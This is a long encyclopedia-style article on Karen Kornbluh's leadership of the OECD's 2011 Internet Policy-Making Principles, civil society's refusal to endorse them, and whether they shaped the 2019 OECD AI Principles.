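# Karen Kornbluh at the OECD: the 2011 Internet Policy-Making Principles and the OECD AI Principles

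## Kornbluh's post at the OECD and the American case for internet principles, 2009 to June 2011

Karen Kornbluh is an American technology policy official who served as US ambassador to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) from August 2009 to June 2012. The OECD is a Paris-based body of mostly rich democracies that agree on common policy standards. At an OECD meeting in June 2011, members agreed on fourteen principles for internet policy-making (the 2011 principles), and Kornbluh led the American effort behind them. The OECD adopted principles for artificial intelligence in May 2019. Whether the 2011 principles served as a model for the AI principles depends partly on who wanted internet principles and why.

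### The OECD and its instruments

The OECD's governing body is its Council, which is made up of ambassadors from the member countries and the European Commission and chaired by the Secretary-General. The OECD says the Council decides by consensus. More than 300 committees and expert groups do the detailed work below it, supported by a Secretariat that now has more than 3,500 staff, by the OECD's count. The organisation had 33 members when Kornbluh described it to an American audience in December 2010, and has 38 now.

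An ambassador to the OECD represents a government on the Council and runs its mission in Paris. The US ambassador leads a team from four federal agencies, according to USCIB's *Yohannes Sworn In as US Ambassador to the OECD*, an American business association's notice about one of Kornbluh's successors. When a questioner once treated the OECD as Kornbluh's own organisation, she replied that she worked for the US government, which she said paid "a lot of the bills" there.

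Agreements among OECD members can take several legal forms, which the OECD sets out in its guide to its instruments. A Decision of the Council binds every member that does not abstain. A Council Recommendation is not legally binding, but it is a political commitment that adherents are expected to do their best to carry out. Ministers or officials at a meeting can also issue a text in their own names, without the Council acting.

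The 2011 principles first appeared in the OECD's *Communiqué on Principles for Internet Policy-Making* (2011), issued by the participants in a meeting on 28-29 June rather than by the Council. That December, the Council turned the principles into a Recommendation and attached the Communiqué only "for information purposes". A Recommendation is an act of governments, whereas a communiqué can list anyone at the meeting who agrees to it. The parties to this one were the member countries, Egypt, and two outside committees.

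Business, engineers and campaigners take part in the OECD's work through those committees. The oldest is the Business and Industry Advisory Committee (BIAC), which the OECD says followed from a Council decision of 1962 and takes part in the vast majority of OECD committees. The Internet Technical Advisory Committee (ITAC) represents engineers and standards bodies. According to its own history, the Council recognised it on 15 January 2009. Civil society groups work through the Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC), which says it was formally recognised after a ministerial meeting in Seoul in 2008. In *OECD support letter CSISAC*, the OECD director Andrew Wyckoff (2015) described its job as bringing such groups together to advise the OECD's digital policy committee.

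These bodies can comment, draft and endorse, but only member governments take part in the consensus that decides.

### Kornbluh's route to Paris

Kornbluh had worked on communications policy since the 1990s. In the Clinton administration, she held several posts at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), where she helped negotiate a world trade agreement on telecommunications. She then became deputy chief of staff at the Treasury. She was policy director for Senator Barack Obama from 2005 to 2008 and wrote the 2008 Democratic platform. The Senate unanimously confirmed her to the OECD post.

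The internet was one part of her job. Her official biography at the German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic think tank, also credits her with leading the effort to open up access to OECD data and with launching the OECD Gender Initiative. It says she "spearheaded the first global internet policymaking principles". "Spearheaded" is fair enough for the American side, and Benton's *Principles of Internet Governance* (2012), a notice for a Washington event, also says she led the US effort. "Global" is more of a stretch for a text agreed by the OECD's members and Egypt.

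### From Seoul to Paris

American officials described the June 2011 meeting as their own initiative. "The U.S. asked for this summit," Kornbluh said on its final day, in *Statement on the OECD's Announcement of Principles for Internet Policy-Making* (2011), a release from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the US Commerce Department that handles internet policy. The release also lists a letter of 20 September 2010 in which she requested a policy forum on the internet economy. Kornbluh (2012) again called the meeting "U.S.-initiated" in *OECD Adopts Recommendation for Internet Policy Making Principles*, written for the State Department in January 2012.

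The OECD already had a mandate before her letter. On 17 and 18 June 2008, ministers and representatives of 39 countries and the European Community met in Seoul and adopted a declaration on the future of the internet economy (OECD, 2008). They invited the OECD to develop "policy and regulatory principles" and asked it to study the role of intermediaries, the internet providers and platforms that carry other people's content. They also asked it to review progress within three years. A review was therefore due by June 2011 in any case, and the United States seems to have added a high-level meeting that would produce a set of principles.

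NTIA later credited Brazil's internet principles with inspiring the OECD's, in *Working with Our Global Partners to Advance an Open Internet* (2014). Kornbluh did not mention Brazil in either of the two speeches in which she explained the project. NTIA published the post shortly after Brazil had hosted a large conference on internet governance, so the credit may partly be a diplomatic courtesy.

Kornbluh said in January 2012 that the idea began inside the administration, as conversations between herself, Daniel Weitzner and Phil Weiser (transcript published as the Brookings Institution's *Principles of Internet Governance*, 2012). Weiser was in the White House, where Weitzner became deputy chief technology officer for internet policy. They then brought in the FCC, NTIA under Lawrence Strickling, and the State Department office of Philip Verveer, who coordinated international communications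 policy. Kornbluh called it "a real team effort" and gave no dates for the early talks.

She first made her full case publicly in an address on 6 December 2010 (Brookings Institution, *Internet Policymaking*, 2010). She began by arguing that in the 1990s the United States set out a light framework for the commercial internet, Europe adopted something similar, and the OECD spread the approach through its guidelines on privacy and electronic commerce. This approach generally avoided making intermediaries police content, which let anyone become a speaker or a seller online.

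She then said that this consensus was fraying, and gave examples:

- Italy had jailed three Google executives over a video that a user posted. (The court had in fact suspended their sentences.)
- German regulators had objected to the arrangement under which American companies received European personal data.
- German courts had ordered online marketplaces to monitor for counterfeit goods.
- China was censoring its internet portals and at times ordering blocks on American e-commerce sites.
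- New bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, were considering frameworks to regulate the internet.

If this went on, companies would have to comply with the strictest rule anywhere, and legitimate business would suffer. Her remedy was a meeting in June to restate the old consensus. She wanted principles that were "a little bit apple pie, but cutting enough" to mean something. Her list of likely contents included due process, transparency, predictable rules, freedom of expression, and government acting as a convener instead of issuing rigid commands. She left out copyright enforcement, and copyright turned out to be a main reason the civil society advisers refused to endorse the result.

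Kornbluh openly acknowledged the American interest. Of the world's top 250 information technology firms, 75 were American, as were eight of the top ten internet companies. An open global network was good for them, and she claimed it was good for everyone else too.

The meeting took place at OECD headquarters in Paris on 28 and 29 June 2011, and by Kornbluh's count 40 countries sent representatives. ITAC (2011) lists among its speakers Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet's basic protocols, and Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web. According to EFF (2011), Katitza Rodriguez of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, attended on behalf of CSISAC.

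Geoff Huston, one of the ITAC delegates, wrote a more critical account, *The Future of the Internet Economy* (2011). He found much of the talk about multistakeholder success self-congratulatory. (In a multistakeholder process, companies, engineers and civil society take part alongside governments.) He also noted that the engineers' main worry got little attention. The internet was running out of addresses under its old numbering system, and Cerf told the meeting that moving to the new one, IPv6, was urgent. The chairman's summary of that session did not mention it, and the Communiqué mentions IPv6 once, in a list of promising technologies next to cloud computing.

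### The three problems

Kornbluh and Weitzner gave the principles a tidier rationale after the text was written. In an op-ed in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution just after the meeting, they named three threats to a single, connected internet. Before listing the same three in her January 2012 keynote, Kornbluh admitted, "I'm not sure we were thinking this clearly at the beginning." She said that afterwards "we knew why we had done it".

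All three rest on the same argument. The internet is useful because it is one network on which anyone can reach anyone without asking permission. A country that walls off or heavily regulates its own part therefore makes the network less valuable for everyone, including people in countries that had no say. No government can fix that alone, so Kornbluh and Weitzner called for collective action and for "a foreign policy that accounts for the Internet".

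Some governments wanted to extend the rules of the old telephone monopolies to the internet, perhaps through the United Nations, and so recover control over information and money. Strickling described the proposals at the same January 2012 event. The ITU's 193 member countries were to meet in Dubai that December to renegotiate a 1988 treaty on international telecommunications. Some had proposed making the ITU's voluntary technical standards mandatory. Others wanted the ITU to take charge of internet names and numbers, which a private body called ICANN coordinates, or to help set what networks charge each other for traffic. Kornbluh answered that countries could meet in an open forum, agree on principles and apply them at home, with no new international authority.

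Kornbluh fully accepted that democracies need to protect privacy, children, consumers and copyright, and to enforce the law online, but she argued that they could do this without restricting the free flow of information. A government could make its rules in public and check them against the principles as it went. She contrasted this with governments that restrict the internet in secret, "in the dead of night". This is the most contestable of the three arguments because it assumes that a good enough process can reconcile these goals with the free flow of information. CSISAC objected that the text had not done so on copyright.

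Iran had just announced plans to disconnect its internet from the rest of the world, and the op-ed named Syria alongside it as a "cyber-autocracy". Nobody expected either government to adopt the OECD principles, but the principles were meant to remove an excuse for restricting the internet by showing that a state could deal with real problems online without denying its citizens the right to speak and associate.

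The December 2010 address is consistent with her remark about hindsight. It mentions all three problems but weights them differently. Most of her examples then were European and concerned disagreements among allies, and the ITU came last. By the summer of 2011, the ITU led the list and the op-ed opened with Iran. In 2010 she had also said the OECD was "a purely economic forum" and would approach free expression mainly as a condition of innovation, whereas the op-ed put human rights alongside growth. The Arab Spring came between the address and the op-ed, and in 2012 she cited it as proof of what the internet could do for democratic movements.

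### Why the OECD, and what was to come next

In the keynote Kornbluh gave three reasons for taking the project to the OECD. It was fairly transparent for an international organisation, and its advisory committees gave outsiders a formal role. It had already produced guidelines on privacy and e-commerce and well-known rankings of broadband access, so the principles would not be "coming out of left field". And because the OECD focused on economic growth, its endorsement would present openness as good for the economy as well as a matter of rights.

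She had been blunter in 2010 about another advantage, that countries such as China would not be deciding. When asked about China, she replied that its partnership with the OECD let it join the conversation, but that the Chinese "quite frankly don't have veto power over what comes out". Strickling made a similar point in a July 2011 speech in Washington, *Remarks by Lawrence E. Strickling* (Strickling, 2011), saying that "ideological similarities" among the members had given the Americans confidence that they would reach agreement. He also called the principles perhaps the clearest statement yet that the United States and like-minded nations opposed regulating the internet by treaty. Huston, who attended the Paris meeting, had already heard an "implicit subtext" aimed at the ITU and suspected groundwork for the coming treaty talks.

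The OECD could not compel anyone, so in 2010 Kornbluh's answer was "naming and shaming". She pointed to the OECD's blacklist of tax havens, saying that countries had signed some 600 tax agreements in the year and a half since its publication. She was less sure that shame would be enough for the internet, and asked how strong a threat, such as a trade complaint, the principles would need behind them.

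The agreement among like-minded countries was meant to be a beginning. Kornbluh saw a group of "fence sitters" between the governments that wanted control and the committed democracies, and hoped to win them over with the principles. In early 2012 she was looking for the next countries to sign on, including poorer ones outside the OECD, which she admitted some people call the rich countries' club. She would appeal to their self-interest by explaining how the internet could help them grow. Strickling had already tried this appeal in Paris. In *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Strickling at the OECD High Level Meeting*, he said that since everyone present already favoured the multistakeholder process, he would address governments in the developing world instead. He planned to take the same message to a UN-sponsored internet forum in Nairobi and to bilateral talks before Dubai.

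The plan was sensible, but most of the undecided governments were outside the OECD, the forum that made agreement easy, and would receive a finished text. India, Indonesia and Senegal had joined the Seoul Declaration of 2008, but none of them was a party to the Communiqué. Egypt was the only non-OECD government that was, and it had also signed at Seoul.

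## The fourteen principles, the civil society refusal and the formal Recommendation, June 2011 to 2012

Strickling had expected the OECD governments to agree, and the open dispute in Paris came from one of the outside committees. The five-page Communiqué gives each of the fourteen principles a short heading and an explanatory paragraph, and the dispute was almost entirely about those paragraphs.

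### What the governments agreed to

The principles fall into six groups. (The grouping is not the OECD's, but the numbers are those the Council used in December 2011.)

| Subject | Principles | What governments should do |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1. Free flow of information; 2. Open, distributed and interconnected internet | Make their laws more compatible, respect fundamental rights, and draw on the bodies that set technical standards |
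| Investment and trade | 3. Investment and competition in fast networks; 4. Cross-border services | Promote affordable broadband with wide coverage, and lower barriers to storing and using data abroad if privacy and security protections are adequate |
| How policy is made | 5. Multistakeholder cooperation; 6. Voluntary codes of conduct; 7. Reliable public data; 8. Transparency, fair process and accountability | Make policy in the open with companies, engineers and civil society, support voluntary codes, and publish data that others can use to judge policies |
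| Users and privacy | 9. Consistent privacy protection; 10. Individual empowerment | Recognise each other's privacy laws where these have the same aims, and help people control their own data |
| Innovation and liability | 11. Creativity and innovation; 12. Limits on intermediary liability | Keep barriers to entry low, protect intellectual property, and limit the liability of internet companies for other people's content |
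| Security and enforcement | 13. Internet security; 14. Priority for enforcement | Encourage market-driven security standards, avoid using security as a pretext for protectionism, and pay for enforcement |

Most of this is advice about what governments "should" or "may" do, and the parties set up no procedure for checking whether governments followed it.

In the second principle, the most pointedly worded, the OECD members and their partners noted that the internet had connected the world without any international regulatory regime, and warned that creating one "could risk undermining its growth". The Americans could quote that sentence at the treaty talks in Dubai.

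Under the sixth principle, governments should encourage companies to deal with fraud and other illegal activity through voluntary codes, but should consider "other policy options" if the companies do not cooperate. A company could reasonably conclude that regulation might follow if it did not volunteer.

### The liability clause

The twelfth principle, "Limit Internet intermediary liability", concerns the legal responsibility of internet providers and platforms for what their users post or send. The parties affirm that appropriate limits on this liability play "a fundamental role", particularly for third-party content. They also address the part intermediaries play in deterring illegal activity. They say that limits on liability promote innovation and the free flow of information and provide "incentives for co-operation".

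American copyright law gives internet companies a "safe harbor" from liability if they take down infringing material once someone informs them of it, as Benton's *OECD Calls on Members to Defend Internet Freedoms* explained. Because this limit on liability is conditional, it gives companies an incentive to cooperate with copyright owners.

Under the fourth sentence, governments "may choose to convene stakeholders" to work out when intermediaries could educate users, "assist rights holders in enforcing their rights or reduce illegal content". These talks should be transparent, keep the burden on intermediaries low and respect fair process. Under the fifth, governments should also weigh the costs and benefits of any resulting policy and check that it is proportionate and compatible with fundamental rights.

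An internet company could read this as supporting its position, because the heading favours it, the paragraph imposes no duty, and any new policy must first pass several tests. A record label could be just as pleased, because the OECD protects only "appropriate" limits, accepts that intermediaries have a part in stopping illegal activity, and invites governments to call them in to discuss it.

People read the principle both ways at the time. Benton summarized it as meaning that governments should shield internet companies from responsibility for what they carry. CSISAC (2011) feared that the Communiqué "might be seen to reinterpret a core principle", the limited liability of companies that merely pass on other people's communications.

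The eleventh principle somewhat favours copyright owners. It includes "norms of responsibility" under which private companies would cooperate voluntarily to protect intellectual property, and "lawful steps to address and deter infringement". It also mentions users' rights and fair process. But it lists intermediaries alongside courts as having "a role to play", whereas CSISAC wanted only courts to decide what was legal.

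### Why the civil society advisers refused

CSISAC had negotiated over the draft for two weeks and found the discussions productive. It supported much of the text, especially the parts on openness and multistakeholder policy-making. But when its members saw the completed draft, they could not agree to endorse it, and they announced this on 28 June, the first day of the meeting. EFF published the announcement, which was made in the name of a coalition of more than 80 groups. CSISAC (2011) set out the objections in a longer statement the same day.

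CSISAC's first objection was that the draft overemphasised the enforcement of intellectual property at the expense of fundamental freedoms, and ignored other reasons for the internet's success. In its release of 29 June, it supported this with a word count of the final version, in which "intellectual property" appears seven times, "enforcement" four times and "liability" twice, while "fair use" and "public domain" do not appear at all. The count is accurate, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because both uses of "liability" are about limiting it and one of the four uses of "enforcement" concerns privacy law. The missing terms are better evidence, since the Communiqué gives no indication that copyright has exceptions.

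CSISAC feared that providers taking "lawful steps" to deter infringement might filter their customers' traffic or block contested material. They might also adopt a "graduated response", cutting off customers after repeated allegations of copyright infringement, without a court ruling on them. CSISAC said this had already happened in at least one country, and pointed out that the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression had just called such disconnections disproportionate and a violation of international human rights law.

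On free expression, CSISAC objected to the word "lawful" in the promises of access to content. Whether a copy of a song or film clip is lawful can depend on whether an exception applies, and CSISAC wanted judges to decide that after due process. It argued that internet providers were neither competent nor appropriate to make that decision, and that asking them to make it would encourage them to delete anything doubtful.

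On privacy, CSISAC objected to the principle on cross-border services because it thought the draft endorsed moving data abroad for cost and efficiency without guaranteeing adequate protection there. The final version makes "appropriate data protection and security measures" a condition, but does not say what counts as appropriate. CSISAC also complained that net neutrality, the rule that providers should not discriminate between the kinds of traffic they carry, was missing.

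CSISAC also complained that it had little time to review late changes to several passages, including "subtle" ones to the liability paragraph, before deciding whether to sign.

CSISAC's announcement of 28 June said the draft advised countries to make intermediaries responsible for deterring copyright infringement, which is stronger than anything in the final text. But CSISAC was right that the text does not require a court order before a provider blocks or removes content. A government that wanted to push providers into policing copyright could cite the Communiqué, as long as it called the arrangement voluntary and consulted people first.

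### The last talks and the endorsements

Governments, business and the technical community agreed to reopen the draft on 28 June, and CSISAC thanked them for it. The OECD's press office said that another drafting session would take place the next morning (Ermert, 2011, *OECD Faces Concerns Over Its Internet Policy Principles*). CSISAC had objected that the draft seemed to put cybersecurity on a level with human rights, and the final version changed this, according to a note in CSISAC's statement. The two sides reached no agreement on other points, and the OECD published the Communiqué on 29 June without CSISAC's endorsement.

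The business committee, BIAC, signed. *OECD Holds Ground On Strong IP Internet Policy Principles* (Ermert, 2011) described the text as slanted towards intellectual property enforcement and said this surprised some people, who had thought the OECD was fairly neutral on the subject.

ITAC, the engineers' committee, also endorsed the text. Constance Bommelaer of the Internet Society, which belonged to ITAC, wrote to the society's chapters that day (Bommelaer (2011), in *ITAC news release*). She conceded that the engineers "had to accept some compromise language" and that there was no full consensus, but thought that recognition of the multistakeholder model outweighed both. She also called the process the first international negotiation in which all stakeholders could take part on an equal footing.

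That last claim is hard to reconcile with CSISAC's complaint about late changes, but the critics largely agreed with her that the process was open. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, said it was far more open than many other international forums, which made the refusal "very difficult" (EDRi's *CSISAC decision not to endorse draft OECD Internet Communiqué* (2011)). The Association for Progressive Communications, another CSISAC member, welcomed the commitment to affordable broadband but criticised an "unmistakable ambivalence towards intermediary liability" (APC (2011)). It argued that much of what the Communiqué credited to intellectual property was the work of unpaid volunteers and open-source projects.

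The American officials said less about the objections. Strickling told the Paris meeting that the multistakeholder process needs compromise and "is no place for policy martyrs". He named nobody, but the remark fits CSISAC, the one committee publicly refusing to sign. Kornbluh and Weitzner did not mention the refusal in their Atlanta Journal-Constitution op-ed. They wrote that the guidelines "make clear" that countries can deal with policy problems without violating fundamental rights, a claim CSISAC disputed.

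The final Communiqué also contradicts itself about who agreed to it. Its opening names BIAC and ITAC as the stakeholders that took part in the agreement, but the text just before the principles reads "we agreed as governments, private sector stakeholders and civil society". That line may have survived from a draft written when CSISAC was expected to sign. Kornbluh left civil society out when she listed the parties in her State Department post of January 2012.

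### The Recommendation of December 2011

On the day the meeting ended, Kornbluh said in the NTIA release that a formal Recommendation was one of the next steps. An OECD speaker later told the UN-sponsored Internet Governance Forum that the plan was to turn the Communiqué into "soft law" (Internet Governance Forum's *Open forum*). The Council, which then represented 34 member countries, adopted the Recommendation on 13 December 2011 (OECD (2011)).

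The Recommendation kept the same fourteen headings and made the principles a political commitment by the members' governments, acting through the OECD Council. The Council also invited non-members to adhere, and told the OECD's committee on information and communications policy to promote the principles and help countries apply them.

The Recommendation changed the form of the text more than its content. In June, CSISAC had argued that everyone could have agreed on a document with less detail about "contentious areas of substantive law". The Recommendation's main text is close to such a document, because it lists only the headings and leaves the explanatory paragraphs to an annex. But the Council recommended that members take account of the principles "as explained in the Communiqué", so its recommendation still covers those paragraphs. The annex repeats the liability paragraph word for word,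 along with the mistaken line about civil society.

CSISAC still welcomed the Recommendation because, according to CSISAC (2011), it envisaged collaborative decision-making that would include civil society's concerns, among them those CSISAC had raised in June. CSISAC looked forward to working out the principles in more detail with the OECD. Two American consumer groups, Consumers Union and Consumer Federation of America, had also issued a statement in June. In *Consumer Groups Applaud Decision by OECD on Internet Principles* (2011), they noted that the OECD committee was still working on the issues that had worried them. The disputed wording had not changed, so the welcome seems to have rested on the prospect of further work.

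The consumer groups also thought that the Recommendation "binds member states", which no Recommendation does.

The Recommendation is probably still in force. It was on the OECD's legal instruments website in December 2025, and a later OECD Recommendation cites it as one of its foundations. This evidence is not conclusive, because the website also includes instruments that the Council has abrogated.

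### The accession test and Dubai

Although the principles were non-binding, they would be among the criteria for judging whether candidates were suitable for OECD membership, according to USCIB's *Business Welcomes OECD Internet Principles* (2011). In her January 2012 keynote, published by the Brookings Institution, Kornbluh said that countries that wanted to join would have to answer the question "how do you comply with these?" Russia was next in line, she said, and she expected "a very interesting conversation".

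Russia had been in accession talks since May 2007 but had completed only five of 22 required reviews by June 2013, according to an Associated Press report in PanARMENIAN.Net's *OECD halts accession talks with Russia* (2014). After a Council meeting on 12 March 2014, during Russia's takeover of Crimea, the OECD postponed the process "for the time being" without giving a reason (Kyiv Post, *Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development suspends Russian accession process*, 2014). The Council formally ended the process on 25 February 2022 in response to Russia's large-scale attack on Ukraine (OECD (2022)). Russia's candidacy therefore provides little evidence about whether the internet test could have changed a government's behaviour.

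At the same event in January 2012, Strickling called the principles "our greatest asset" for the disputes ahead, chiefly the ITU's treaty conference in Dubai. The conference ran from 3 to 14 December 2012, after Kornbluh had left her post.

The conference ended with states split over the revised treaty. Pepper and Sharp, of the network equipment company Cisco, counted 151 states at the conference, of which 89 signed. DW (2012) put the number that refused at 55, which leaves seven unaccounted for. Russia and China supported the treaty. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Denmark, Australia and the Czech Republic refused to sign, according to *WCIT Watch Day 11*, a report by the American digital rights group CDT. Many of the refusing states objected to provisions on internet security and spam, and to a resolution on the ITU's future role in internet policy. Terry Kramer, who led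 the American delegation, said that internet policy "must be multi-stakeholder driven" (Inside Global Tech's *New ITU Regulations Face En Masse Rejection* (2012)).

Kramer's argument matches the second and fifth principles, which all six of those refusing countries had agreed to as OECD members. It is less clear that the principles caused the refusals, because the United States held this view before the Paris meeting and its OECD partners probably did too. The principles may have helped these governments present a common case. They did little to win over Kornbluh's "fence sitters", since well over half of the states at the conference signed.

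### Were they the "first global" principles?

Kornbluh's official biography overstates both the novelty and the reach of the 2011 principles by describing them as the "first global internet policymaking principles". The Communiqué had the agreement of 35 governments, fewer than one in five of the ITU's members. More governments had backed the Seoul Declaration in 2008.

Others had adopted principles for the internet before the OECD did. Brazil adopted its set, which NTIA credited as an inspiration, in 2009. The Council of Europe had issued recommendations on internet filters and on the internet's public service value in 2007 and 2008, and was preparing a declaration on internet governance when the OECD met. G8 leaders had agreed on a few key principles a month earlier. On the eve of the Communiqué's adoption, Ermert called the OECD "yet another intergovernmental institution" to take up the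 task.

The 2011 principles were probably the first detailed set for internet policy that governments on several continents had negotiated with business and technical groups and then adopted as a formal instrument. By comparison, Brazil's principles were national, the Council of Europe is a regional body, and the G8 had eight member countries.

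## From the internet principles to the OECD AI Principles, 2016 to 2026

The OECD began work on AI in 2016, five years after it agreed on the internet principles. Japan chaired the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, that year and put AI before its ministers. Makiko Yamada, the Japanese vice-minister who had been in charge of that discussion, told an OECD session in November 2019 that Japan had circulated a draft list of eight principles: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability, according to the transcript in the Internet Governance Forum's *OF #39 Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Comparing the list with the OECD's final text, she thought it "not bad for the first trial". Karine Perset, an OECD official, told the same session that the organisation started its AI work after the G7 meeting, when Japan encouraged it to study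 the subject and hold events.

The OECD held a forum on AI in 2016 and a conference in 2017, according to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In May 2018 its digital policy committee agreed to form an expert group to work out what a set of principles should cover.

The OECD lists 55 members of this group. Governments and the European Commission supplied 33 of them, a majority even in this part of the process, which was open to non-government participants. The 33 included delegates from Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which are not OECD members. The business committee, BIAC, had four seats, CSISAC and the trade unions' committee had two each, and the engineers' committee, ITAC, had one. The other 13 members were invited experts from organizations such as OpenAI, DeepMind, Harvard, MIT and UNESCO.

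The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee then turned the group's proposals into a draft Recommendation and approved it on 15 March, as Dixon (2019) recorded in *OECD draft Council Recommendation of AI is now final*. Pam Dixon, who runs the World Privacy Forum, a campaign group, was one of the invited experts. On 22 May 2019, 42 countries adopted the Recommendation, including all 36 OECD members and Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania (OECD (2019)).

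In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes China, Russia, India and Indonesia, welcomed AI principles taken from the OECD's. Perset called the two sets "similar" at the 2019 session, and Yoichi Iida, the Japanese official who had led the G20 talks, corrected her, saying "actually, they are identical". Within six weeks, the AI Principles had reached several of the large undecided countries that Kornbluh had hoped to win over with the internet principles.

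### The five principles and five recommendations

The Recommendation has two halves. The first contains five principles, most of which concern "AI actors", the OECD's term for people and organisations with an active role in an AI system's life, including those who deploy or operate it. In the 2019 wording, published by the OECD, they are:

- **Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.** Everyone with a stake in AI should steer it towards outcomes that benefit people and the planet, such as less inequality and a protected natural environment.
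- **Human-centred values and fairness.** Those who build and run AI should uphold democratic values, human rights and the rule of law, and build in safeguards such as the "capacity for human determination".
- **Transparency and explainability.** People should know when they are dealing with an AI system. Anyone it harms should get enough plain information about how it reached its result to challenge that result.
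- **Robustness, security and safety.** Systems should work properly and pose no unreasonable safety risk, even under foreseeable misuse. AI actors should be able to trace the data and decisions behind a result, and should manage risks throughout the system's life.
- **Accountability.** AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other principles.

In the second half, the OECD makes five recommendations to governments. They should invest in AI research and open datasets, and foster the infrastructure and data-sharing arrangements that AI needs. They should let developers test systems in controlled settings and adapt regulation where necessary. They should prepare workers for changes in the labour market and cooperate internationally, including on technical standards and ways of measuring progress.

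Four of the five principles include a qualification about context and the "state of art". A company could use this wording to argue that nobody can yet fully explain its system's output. The word "appropriate" had allowed similar leeway in the 2011 clause on intermediary liability.

### The two texts compared

| Subject | 2011 internet principles | 2019 AI Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights and rule of law | Governments should ground internet policy in both | AI actors should respect both throughout a system's life |
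| Multistakeholder process | A principle of its own, covering how governments make policy | No separate principle; governments should work with others on jobs, standards and international cooperation |
| Transparency | Open policy-making, and usable information for internet users about their rights | AI actors should disclose when people are dealing with AI and help them understand and challenge results |
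| Accountability | Policies should make parties answerable "where appropriate" | AI actors are accountable for how their systems work |
| Security | Market-driven standards, with no use of security as cover for protectionism | Systems should be secure and safe, and AI actors should manage the risks |
| Codes or standards | Voluntary codes of conduct, and technical standards reached by consensus | Global technical standards reached by consensus; no mention of codes of conduct |
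| Cross-border compatibility | More compatible laws, mutual recognition of privacy laws and fewer barriers to data | International cooperation and interoperable standards; the 2024 update adds interoperable governance |
| Liability | Appropriate limits for internet intermediaries | Nothing |
| Intellectual property | A recurring theme, including voluntary enforcement by companies | One mention, as an area of existing law that already applies to AI |

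The two sets of principles differ mainly in whom they address. In 2011 governments were mostly advising themselves on how to make internet policy and what to avoid, such as an international regulatory regime or heavy liability for intermediaries. In 2019 the OECD Council also called on AI actors to put the five principles into practice. The Council has no power over companies, but a company can read the first half of the Recommendation as a list of things to do.

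The 2011 text did discuss companies, for example in the passages on voluntary codes and copyright, but it dealt mostly with how far they should police what other people did on their networks. The AI Principles cover a company's own systems. Carolyn Nguyen of Microsoft, a member of the expert group, told the Internet Governance Forum that the "really unique" part was recognising that organisations which deploy and operate AI have responsibilities too, not only the technology provider. Microsoft had an interest in this view, because it means that Microsoft's customers share the responsibility.

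The two projects also started from different assumptions. Kornbluh and her colleagues thought the internet already worked and that governments might spoil it. The AI Recommendation rests on the view that people would not adopt AI widely unless they could trust it, so it calls for safeguards as well as a favourable climate for innovation.

The Council also required more follow-up on the AI Recommendation. In 2011 it had asked the committee only to publicise the internet principles and help countries apply them (OECD). In 2019 it told the committee to write practical guidance, monitor what countries did and report back within five years.

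### Is there a documentary link?

The preamble of the 2019 Recommendation lists eight earlier OECD instruments by name and number, including guidelines on privacy, cryptography and multinational enterprises. It does not list the 2011 Recommendation, although the preamble would be the obvious place to acknowledge the internet principles if they had been a model for the AI Principles.

The Cancún Declaration, which is on the list, provides an indirect link. Ministers adopted it in Mexico in June 2016 (OECD (2016)). They named five OECD Recommendations as "a robust foundation" for digital policy, listing the internet principles first, and repeated almost word for word the Communiqué's sentence about preserving the internet's openness while meeting other public goals.

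But this link is as much evidence against the AI Principles being descended from the internet principles as for it. The AI Principles directly cite the other four Recommendations that the ministers named in Cancún, which cover consumer protection, digital security, cryptography and privacy, and leave out only the internet principles. The drafters gave no reason. It is hard to believe that they had forgotten the internet principles, but they may have thought that a text about broadband, open networks and intermediaries had little to do with AI.

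Some wording did carry over. The Communiqué praised "consensus driven technical standards", the ministers in Cancún called for "multi-stakeholder, consensus-driven" work on global standards, and governments adopting the AI Recommendation promised to promote standards described in the same terms. The Communiqué's call for internationally comparable metrics also has a close match in the 2019 Recommendation. These phrases show that the same institution wrote the texts, but the second match in particular is weak evidence of borrowing, because the OECD compiles comparable statistics on almost everything.

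The Council removed the list of instruments when it revised the AI Recommendation in 2024. The preamble now refers only to OECD standards on privacy, digital security, consumer protection and responsible business conduct, and still does not mention internet policy.

### The same committee and some of the same people

The institutional continuity is much easier to establish, because the same committee proposed both the 2011 Recommendation and, under a new name, the AI Recommendation. The OECD has renamed the committee three times, most recently as the Digital Policy Committee in 2024, according to its *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024).

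Andrew Wyckoff directed the OECD's science and technology directorate from July 2009 to July 2023, according to his CV, Brookings' *Andrew W. Wyckoff* (2023). He was therefore in charge of the staff work for both texts. Fiona Alexander, an official at NTIA, was one of three American members of the AI expert group. According to her biography, CEPA's *Fiona Alexander*, the United States "led the development of Internet policymaking principles" and "joined" the agreement on AI during her tenure. These verbs fit the other evidence that Japan, not the United States, started the AI project.

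Daniel Weitzner had discussed the original idea for the internet principles with Kornbluh, and the RSA Conference biography *Danny Weitzner* credits him with responsibility for them in the White House. He later founded MIT's Internet Policy Research Initiative, which hosted one of the AI expert group's meetings. MIT News reported that the initiative ran its own AI policy congress alongside a two-day OECD meeting. Weitzner was not a member of the expert group, though two other people from MIT were.

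People who worked on both projects could easily have carried ideas from one to the other. None of this shows that they did.

Wyckoff, the best-placed witness, co-wrote an account of where the AI Principles came from. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) traces them to Japan's 2016 proposal to the G7 for a study of "networked AI", which the OECD then took up. This agrees with what Perset and Yamada said in 2019. The article discusses internet governance only as a general parallel, citing ICANN as proof that groups of stakeholders can govern something internationally for a long time. It also treats the internet's history as a warning, because harmful information spread through its networks and engineers had to add security and privacy afterwards.

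The article is about how to organise AI governance now and covers the history of the principles in only a few sentences, so Wyckoff may have seen connections that he had no reason to mention. Still, he oversaw both texts and could have named the internet principles as a model, but he named the G7 instead.

### Rival ancestors

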